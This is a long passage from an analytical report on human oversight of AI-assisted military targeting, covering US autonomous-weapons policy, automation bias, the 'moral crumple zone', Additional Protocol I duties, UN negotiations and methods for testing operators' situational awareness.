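American policy is closer to this view than many people suppose. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

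The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper, according to which no single level of judgement suits every context. The Service says the directive requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A captain who switches on an automatic missile defence at sea could meet that requirement, while an officer who uses the same kind of system over a town might not.

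The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Weapons must perform reliably "under realistic conditions", in the words of a Department of Defense summary, and those who authorise or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Some weapons need an additional senior review before formal development and again before troops receive them.

The phrase about human judgement dates from the original directive of 2012. The Pentagon's 2023 rewrite added a flowchart for approvals and a working group to oversee them, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous. The criticism is fair, because nobody can tell from the words alone which weapons would fail the requirement. Requiring a person to approve every shot would be clearer, but it would also rule out ship defences that must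 fire within seconds. The Pentagon could have avoided both problems by setting different requirements for different weapons and places.

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It therefore appears not to cover software that only places a school on a list of proposed targets, even if it covers the missile that hits the school.

President Trump ordered another revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it, until 3 September. News outlets do not appear to have reported a new version by early December, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine that April without telling the public. Unless it has also replaced the directive without announcing it, the 2023 text still applies. Congress may also write "appropriate levels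 of human judgment" into law, through a draft defence bill described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could not rewrite a law as he can a directive, but the word "appropriate" would be just as flexible.

### The case for speed

If a drone will hit a base in ten seconds, requiring someone to study it before firing amounts to deciding not to shoot it down. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies this concern about delay to military AI in general, treating moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI that does not perfectly follow its users' intentions.

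The targeting doctrine of April 2026 applies similar reasoning to the choice of targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. By that account, the doctrine describes a possible future rather than current practice.

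In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

The argument from speed is convincing for incoming missiles and drones. It is much weaker for the depot, which has stood in the same place for years. An army might still want to strike hundreds of such buildings a day to win sooner, but the time pressure would then result from its own choice.

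Haste can also undermine the testing this view depends on. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone systems. The order calls for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This avoids duplicate work, but a new risk could go unreviewed if nobody notices the change.

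### When conditions change

Pfaff describes a tool that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for convoys, based on records of attacks and other incidents. Convoys stopped using one road because it was too dangerous, so the records showed no recent attacks there. The tool then recommended the road, and a convoy that took it came under attack and lost soldiers.

The tool apparently treated an absence of attacks as a sign of safety. A convoy commander needs to know the risk per trip, which can't be calculated from attack counts on a road nobody uses. The software was still working, but its advice became misleading because people had stopped using the road to avoid attacks. A driver who remembered this could have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about the software.

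A labelling model that works well on desert roads may fail under trees, and *Reliability Standards* adds that reliability also depends on the user. For example, a marine who keeps sand out of a rifle in the desert will have less trouble with it than a novice. A system's reliability should therefore be judged for a particular task, place and user. The article also describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source and generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If one hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked as its designers predicted, and the fault lies with whoever fired it there.

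Defenders reply that monitoring and operating limits can deal with such changes. The convoy tool could count trips and withhold a rating for any road that nobody uses. Software could compare each new image with those used in testing and warn the analyst when snow or foliage makes it too different. Both checks can run all day without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. An army could also ban radio-seeking missiles near civilian transmitters.

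Most rules set in advance guard only against changes that somebody anticipated. If an army hands a depot over to a town and the town opens a school in it, the satellite image may be as sharp as before and the labelling model's confidence score just as high. A limit on the age of database entries works better here because it would block a strike on the building even if nobody had guessed that it might become a school. But it would also block strikes on real depots with old entries, and commanders in a hurry would have reason to ask for a longer limit.

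People also have to run the checks. *Reliability Standards* predicts that autonomous weapons will need roboticists, computer scientists and armaments specialists, whose understanding of a system's limits affects how reliable it is in combat. On this view, the person who needs to be well informed may be a technician watching the whole system rather than the officer who approves a strike. That is reasonable for a ship's defences on the open sea, where missiles are much alike. In a town, the technician could confirm that every sensor and model is working normally without knowing that there is a school bus in the yard.

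## The view that human approval is too weak a safeguard

Armies count on the officer who approves a strike to notice the bus in the yard. Some critics of military AI agree that a person has to do this, because a rule written in advance won't catch it and neither will a technician watching the sensors. But they doubt that asking an officer for approval gives her a real chance to notice anything.

Koch and Devitt hold people responsible only for what they could understand and control. By that standard, approving a strike doesn't make an officer responsible for it if she had no means of judging it. Critics can therefore accept the argument for responsible operators and still reject the approval step that armies offer in answer to it. They want meaningful human control, which means that people have informed and effective influence over the use of force, not merely a formal role. An article on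 Just Security, a law and policy site, warns that many approaches to governing military AI assume that human control will protect civilians, even though people nominally in control may trust the software too much.

### How software can settle a decision before anyone approves it

Suppose the software searches a town of 4,000 buildings and lists 30 as possible targets. The officer can remove a building from the list, but she can't easily tell what the software left out. She sees no warning about the bus if no model flagged it, and she doesn't see the option of blocking a road at night instead of bombing. An essay in War on the Rocks, a site on military strategy, calls this danger the "triage trap", in which AI determines which options a commander sees.

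The options shown are all ways of hitting the building, which the screen labels a depot. Militaries are also bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). If an estimate of that harm starts from the label "depot", it may include a few guards and no children. It would then reassure her, although it is the one figure that could have made her hesitate.

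Research on courts suggests that this kind of framing matters. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Seeing an algorithm's risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and Green adds that people do this without realising it. Although these experiments did not involve choosing targets, an officer whose screen shows fuel and flight time but not the age of the database entry could easily give more weight to the displayed information in the same way.

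She may also have little time. The War on the Rocks essay calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes the whole command reviews one target at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour per target, and staff may have studied many of the opening day's targets weeks earlier. But adding targets with software is far easier than training more people to review them. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* asks when their validation becomes a fiction.

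An officer has to do more work to refuse a target than to approve it, because she must find a reason that isn't on the screen and defend it to her commander while more targets arrive. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that some militaries use interfaces that resemble video games, with points that earn a battalion more weapons. Under such a scheme, a unit that spends an hour questioning whether to strike a bus loses time it could have used to earn points.

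### The moral crumple zone

If the missile hits the school, investigators will find the officer's approval in the records, and she may take more of the blame than she deserves. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

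One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a key tank, so operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The designers had left out the gauge, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter that clogged and set off the accident. But newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

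In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had little experience of flying without such automation. One pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose then rose so high that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. All 228 people aboard died. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

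Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after the handover counts as the pilot's. An army could similarly class its software as advisory. Every wrongful strike would then be an operator's mistake by definition, because the software only makes recommendations.

She doesn't claim that the operators at Three Mile Island were blameless, since their actions made the accident worse. She is writing about how the public, particularly in America, assigns blame, not about legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine and its maker were blamed in the press and in lawsuits. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.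 A wrongful strike, by contrast, may make the news within hours, when the public knows little about the software.

### Why a rule about oversight can make matters worse

Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of the algorithms that governments use, for example in courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. An agency can get around a restriction on purely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "approve".

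Giving reviewers real discretion may not help much either. Judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also sees a contradiction in asking an agency's staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm the agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

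He also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look respectable. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief had supplied the system and had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

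Even perfect reviewers would not answer this criticism. Green argues that good quality control makes a use that is unjust in itself harder to oppose. A reviewer could remove every school from a target list without settling whether an army should strike hundreds of targets a day.

Green studied civil government, which is an imperfect comparison for war. Targeting staff work in teams with legal advisers, which may make them better reviewers than a lone caseworker. But the children in the school cannot appeal against a strike the way a defendant can appeal against a judge's mistake.

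### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, members of the US Congress heard these doubts applied to military AI at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The hearing notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists no serving official or software company, so nobody who runs such a system was there to answer the critics.

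Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, doubted that a person who presses an approval button controls an attack if that person lacks the time and information to judge it. Her doubt applies to Ukraine as well as America. Ukrainian developers stress that people keep control of lethal decisions, but The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes battlefield pressures that are pushing the boundaries of that control.

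Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, proposed deciding where AI belongs by asking whether a task suits statistical inference, how the system could fail in the environment where troops use it, and whether people can audit it.

Statistical inference suits the task of labelling a truck at the depot, because a model can learn from thousands of pictures of trucks. But whether this building has changed hands is a fact about one place, which a model can't learn from pictures of other depots. A wrong label may waste a missile in an empty desert but can kill children in a town. An audit would have to show where the word "depot" came from and who last checked it. An army can ask about all of this before it gives anyone an approval button, so the burden of meeting the tests falls on the people who choose the system.

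### Redesigning oversight

Some critics conclude that armies should keep the software and rebuild the review around it. The War on the Rocks essay urges allied governments to agree which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate these systems. It borrows a distinction from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. For example, it might be lawful to strike an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire and is about to move to an unknown location. According to the essay, no algorithm can settle whether to go ahead, so a person has to make that choice and answer for it.

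The essay also proposes a second AI system that continually tests each of the first one's recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could help if the second system draws on different information. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, both will misidentify the school as a depot. Someone also has to read the second system's objections, which takes some of the time the first one saved.

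A bipartisan bill in Congress offers a simpler check. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it becomes law, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would require more of an officer than clicking to approve a target, but it might not save the school. A person listed the building as a depot years ago, and that entry could count as a non-AI source. The rule would also need to require recent evidence.

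*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. The directive would then cover software that only proposes targets.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and win public approval. Armies would resist publishing such reports because an enemy could read them, but they could still run the experiments. For example, trainers could slip known schools and clinics into a target list during an exercise and count how many the reviewers remove.

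### Prohibiting some uses

Other critics want to ban certain uses. According to Hehir, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups seek a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and 130 governments support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

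Better software would not remove every reason to ban autonomous weapons. Hehir argues that a weapon able to tell friend from foe could also help a regime hunt down a particular group. But a ban would not cover the depot list, because a person approves that strike. The ban could also have the loophole that Green found in civil law. A government could add an approval button to a forbidden weapon, give the operator three seconds to press it and call the result decision support.

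To close the loophole, a treaty would have to define control. Hehir asks for clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, review before deployment, and limits on where, when and how armies use these systems. These demands are close to what the redesigners want. The War on the Rocks essay explains that they don't rely on bans because governments can prohibit a physical weapon, but a judgement that is part of a process is much harder to regulate.

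### What a weak check still catches

A poor reviewer may still be better than none. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 rightly disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch and did not alert his superiors. Keating also describes a false AI-assisted report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship before the error came to light. However, Petrov had only one supposed attack to assess rather than a list of hundreds.

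Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and tired reviewers catch 20 of the errors. The army then makes 30 wrongful strikes instead of 50, which is a clear gain if it would have used the software anyway. But suppose its commanders would have refused to use the software without reviewers, and would instead have struck 200 targets chosen by older methods with the same error rate. They would have made 10 wrongful strikes, so adding reviewers leads to 20 more. The army also hits 780 more targets in total, which a commander may think justifies the additional mistakes.

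The Pentagon's strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater danger, which suggests that the Pentagon would press ahead with or without a strong review. If so, removing the approving officer would only make things worse. Green objects to treating the presence of human reviewers as proof that a system is safe to use, but he doesn't propose removing them in general.

People who want informed operators, people who trust tested systems and people who doubt that human approval is enough disagree about whether the law of war requires someone to judge each attack or only sound limits set beforehand. They also disagree about whether operators can know what they are approving when software proposes hundreds of targets a day, and whether training and better displays can stop them from deferring to it. Software that raises legal and moral objections might sharpen an officer's judgement, or it might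 give her one more recommendation to accept. When a missile hits a school, they hold different people responsible: the officer who approved the strike, the engineers and commanders who set the limits, or the leaders who bought the system and decided how fast it should run.

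## What the law of war requires people to know and decide

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no treaty on targeting software. Its main rules on attacks come from Additional Protocol I, which diplomats added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, long before Maven. Whether these rules require a person to judge each attack depends on how lawyers read the exact wording of a few articles.

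### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The most basic rule is distinction. Armies must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may not direct attacks at civilians or their property. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If a former ammunition depot is now a school, an old database entry listing it as a depot doesn't make it a lawful target.

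A tank is a military objective by nature, whatever it is being used for, but a bus carrying soldiers is one only because of its use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a similar example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes. An ordinary building that soldiers once filled with ammunition may likewise no longer be a military objective, because its status also depends on its use.

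The Protocol also has rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The rule for objects, in Article 52, is narrower. If an attacker is unsure whether a place "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a home, school or place of worship, is being used to help the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This presumption clearly applies when an officer suspects that fighters are using a known school, but less clearly when she can't tell whether a building is a school or a depot, because a lawyer could argue that nobody has shown the building to be normally civilian. Under that reading, an army could avoid the presumption by knowing less about its targets.

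Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the Protocol does not specify how much harm a given advantage can justify.

Article 57 adds precautions for people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, such as by using a smaller bomb or striking at night. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least, which is hard if the software has shown them only one. Someone must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes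 apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties don't end when the commander approves the strike. In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the speaker describes precaution as a continuous obligation that can last into the attack itself and falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given rank, but the speaker sees no reason to read the Protocol that way. On the speaker's reading, a drone pilot who sees children at the gate and has the power to abort must do so, regardless of how the building is classified in the approved file.

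### Which states the rules bind

By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). They include Britain, Germany, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. Israel never signed it. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, so it did not bind either of them when they went to war in 2026.

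Customary law fills most of this gap. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law, and it binds even states that haven't joined a treaty. The ICRC published a large study of these rules in 2005. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, matches the duties in Article 57 to Rules 15 to 20 of that study. An ICRC casebook also places the rules on fighting in both Protocol I and customary law, which applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. The 2005 study isn't law, though, and governments dispute parts of it.

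States disagree most about how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual used to state that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. Under a 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An old database entry counts as information, so an American officer and a German one might still disagree about whether the presumption protects a building listed in it.

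### The reasonable commander

In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance, which never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction. The judges thought that it had been unnecessary, but that the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have justified it. Lawyers still judge a decision by what was known when it was made.

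Sincerity isn't enough, however. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander standard. A commander who makes a reasonable mistake has not broken the rule, even if children die. A commander who believes something that no reasonable officer would have believed may well have broken it. (Criminal guilt is a further question, with requirements of its own.)

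Targeting software can both raise and lower this standard. It makes more information available, so a court can expect a commander to have looked at more. But nobody can read 179 data sources, and if every headquarters relies on the same labels, relying on them may come to seem reasonable. The standard would then excuse automation bias because everyone shared it. One way to prevent this is to ask what a reasonable commander would know about the software as well as about the target.

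### A building rated 90 percent likely to be a depot

Suppose the software now rates the building 90 percent likely to be an ammunition depot, and that the rating is accurate in the sense that nine of every ten buildings with this score are depots. Real scores are often not accurate in this sense, but even if this one is, people still have to do most of the legal work.

*Doubt.* The Protocol sets no percentage for doubt. A one-in-ten chance of hitting a school is doubt in the everyday sense, but if any doubt at all ruled out an attack, armies could hardly ever fire. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption about persons only where "substantial doubt" remained after a commander had assessed the information, but it didn't set a number either. It also matters whether the remaining 10 percent is the chance that the building is a school or the chance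 that it is a disused barn, and a score of 90 percent doesn't distinguish between the two.

An army may still set a numerical threshold for confidence. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports about Lavender, the Israeli system, were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. On their account, its use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. If so, people did decide how much doubt to tolerate, but for a whole class of targets at once. With a threshold of 90 percent, a list of 30 buildings that just pass will contain about three mistakes, and the officer who approves the list can't tell from the scores which buildings those are.

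*Verification.* The duty to verify a target requires doing everything feasible, so a system's confidence score cannot satisfy it alone. If a drone is available and the officer has all morning, she has not met the duty until somebody has used it to look at the target, even if the score is 99 percent. Under rocket fire, a score of 90 percent might be the best anyone could get.

A single observation can reverse a judgement about what a building is. Suppose the building is either a depot or a school, and the odds before anyone looks are nine to one in favour of a depot. Suppose also that a school bus stands outside a school on 90 percent of weekday mornings, but outside a depot on only 1 percent. If drone footage from a weekday morning then shows a school bus outside, the odds become 9 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.90, or one to ten, so the chance that the building is a depot falls to about 9 percent.

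The score indicates only what the building is. Judging proportionality also requires knowing how many people live next door, how useful the ammunition is to the enemy and how far the blast would reach. Even if the building is certainly a depot, whether killing a family of five in the neighbouring house would be excessive could depend on whether the depot holds a few crates or supplies every rocket launcher in the district.

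A planner should not use the score to discount civilian deaths in this comparison. If the building would hold 120 children as a school, a 10 percent chance of being wrong gives an "expected" 12 deaths, but a blast that kills everyone inside would kill either 120 children or none. More importantly, if the building is only a school, there is no military advantage to weigh against their deaths. The attack would have hit a civilian object, so the children would not be incidental victims of an attack on a depot. Distinction and the duty to verify guard against that mistake, and even a large military advantage shouldn't override them. A reasonable commander would still want more certainty when an error could kill 120 children than when it could destroy an empty barn.

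Estimates of civilian deaths raise a similar problem. Some militaries have used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. The cut-off was meant to send hard cases to more senior staff, but it does harm when people assume that any strike below it is proportionate. With a cut-off of five and an estimate of four, a strike can go ahead without anyone asking whether four deaths are too many for a half-empty store. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that relying too heavily on computed estimates could displace the contextual judgement that proportionality needs and make civilian harm seem normal.

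### Whether a human has to make these judgements

Lawyers disagree about whether people may fulfil their duties under the law of war by letting software make the judgements those duties require. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) raises this question about decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Both sides can accept that a machine has no legal duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

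Those who think a human must judge can cite Article 57, which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The rule on proportionality refers to what someone expects and anticipates, and to what is excessive, and only a person can hold an expectation in a sense that a court could later examine. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, extend the concern to software that only gives advice, rejecting the idea that it deserves little legal scrutiny because a human makes the decision. Kahn and colleagues cite them among scholars who fear that operators may turn from active decision-makers into passive recipients of the software's output. If an officer signs a decision based on an estimate of civilian harm that she couldn't explain, it is doubtful that anyone has judged whether the attack is proportionate.

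Other lawyers reply that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must carry it out. Commanders already rely on radar, other people's reports and computer models of bomb blast. These lawyers read "those who plan or decide" as identifying the people who must make sure the analysis happens. On this view, if a machine could one day do the analysis as well as a person or better, insisting on a human would put a formality ahead of protecting civilians.

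The law considers how an attacker decided to strike as well as the outcome. Attacking a building that nobody bothered to check breaches the duty to verify, even if the building turns out to be full of shells. A strike that kills children can be lawful if it resulted from a careful and reasonable mistake. So although people sometimes describe this second position as concerned only with the right outcome, a defender of machine judgement has to show that the machine goes through an adequate process. A low error rate is only part of the evidence for that.

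A model's factual judgements are easier to test than its value judgements. Engineers can check whether it tells trucks from buses by looking at the vehicles, but they have no similar way to check whether five deaths were excessive. A model could learn to predict what experienced commanders would conclude, and it might even be more consistent than they are, since commanders disagree with each other. But it would be reproducing past judgements, including bad ones, and someone would still have to decide that those were the judgements to copy. The Protocol's wording seems to allow a great deal of automation in verification. It gives better grounds for requiring a person to decide what is excessive, although it never explicitly requires this.

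Defenders of current practice usually don't base their case on machine judgement. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE defends Israel's use of AI by arguing that its procedures confine the software to gathering intelligence early in the targeting process. Under these procedures, legal advisers and others later check both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. If those checks are thorough, Dorsey and Bo's worry is much weaker. But the article describes what the procedures require, which doesn't show how closely tired staff follow them. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sets the promise that AI will improve compliance with the law against reports from Gaza suggesting that decision support can make unlawful harm worse in some circumstances.

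### What states have agreed about operators

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits, can judge its use in context and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide how much understanding is enough.

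The UN talks have gone into more detail, but only about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft defines these weapons by their ability to attack without an operator's intervention. Software that puts the school on a list for an officer to approve therefore falls outside the definition, and it appears to fall outside the Pentagon's directive too.

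The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons it covers, and it uses the word "should" for most of the following measures. A human should assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft also asks states to provide understandable displays, train operators and those in the chain of command, and "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

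The December draft asked states to ensure that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do, but this changed in the final week. In September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would ensure only that a system *can* be understood, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is more realistic, but it asks much less of an army, which could meet the requirement with a manual that no operator has read.

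The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but objects that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An operator who can't predict a weapon's behaviour or trace its output will struggle to exercise the judgement that the report still calls for.

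Governments also disagree about what the agreed words mean. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye said in a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It added that the word "must" reflects only obligations that each state already has, and noted that it isn't a party to Protocol I. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance but wants each state to choose the form of that control, as its delegate explained at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States therefore agreed on the phrase "human judgement" without settling whether existing law requires it.

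That Review Conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year, and that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". A group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

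Neither the September report nor the November mandate creates new duties for armies, which remain bound by customary law and, if their states are parties to it, by Protocol I. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to ensure, according to their level of responsibility, that their troops know their obligations under the Conventions and the Protocol, but it doesn't mention software. Article 57 may be more useful, because it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify its targets. An army can easily tell an officer that the model that labelled her target list does badly under trees. If it doesn't tell her, it would find it hard to argue that it did everything feasible.

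## Can operators keep an accurate picture at the speed of AI?

How much a person can check depends partly on how much she can take in. An officer who supervises fast software may be unable to follow it, or she may misread a building and still feel sure that she understands it. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and have developed ways to test what an operator knows.

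### Testing what an operator knows

Mica Endsley, who defined situational awareness as perception, comprehension and projection, also devised the best-known test of it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While operators work in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the task at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. In the depot example, the experimenter might ask what is parked in the yard, who uses the building and who will be inside at ten tomorrow. An officer who gets only the first answer right has perceived the bus but hasn't understood what it means.

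SAGAT partly tests memory. An officer who has forgotten the age of a database entry, but could look it up in two seconds, scores no better than one who never thought about it. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the screens on and the task running. The experimenter asks a question and times the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator knew the fact or knew where to find it. But the question can change what the operator knows, because an officer who hears "How old is this entry?" will check.

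The Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is cheaper, because operators simply rate themselves after the task. In its short form they give three scores from 1 to 7: the demands the situation made on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and how well they understood what was going on (U). The result is

SA = U − (D − S).

Suppose one officer has a quiet morning and never notices the bus. She rates demand 2, available attention 5 and understanding 6, which gives a score of 9. Her colleague sees the bus and realises that she doesn't know who uses the building. She rates demand 6, attention 6 and understanding 3, which gives a score of 3. The first officer's score is three times her colleague's, even though she is about to bomb a school and her colleague has begun to doubt the target.

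People can't rate their knowledge of things they don't know they missed. In 2020, Endsley compared self-ratings of situational awareness with objective tests across many studies and found them only weakly related. An army can still use self-ratings to learn that its staff feel overloaded. But officers' reports that a new platform has improved their situational awareness are mainly evidence of their confidence. The public figures on Maven, which count users, targets and hours saved, don't measure awareness either. An army can test awareness by pausing an exercise to question its staff, though it can't do this during a war.

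### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets the hardest part of the job, with less practice and without a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that workers in process plants would arrive up to half an hour early to get this feel before they took control.

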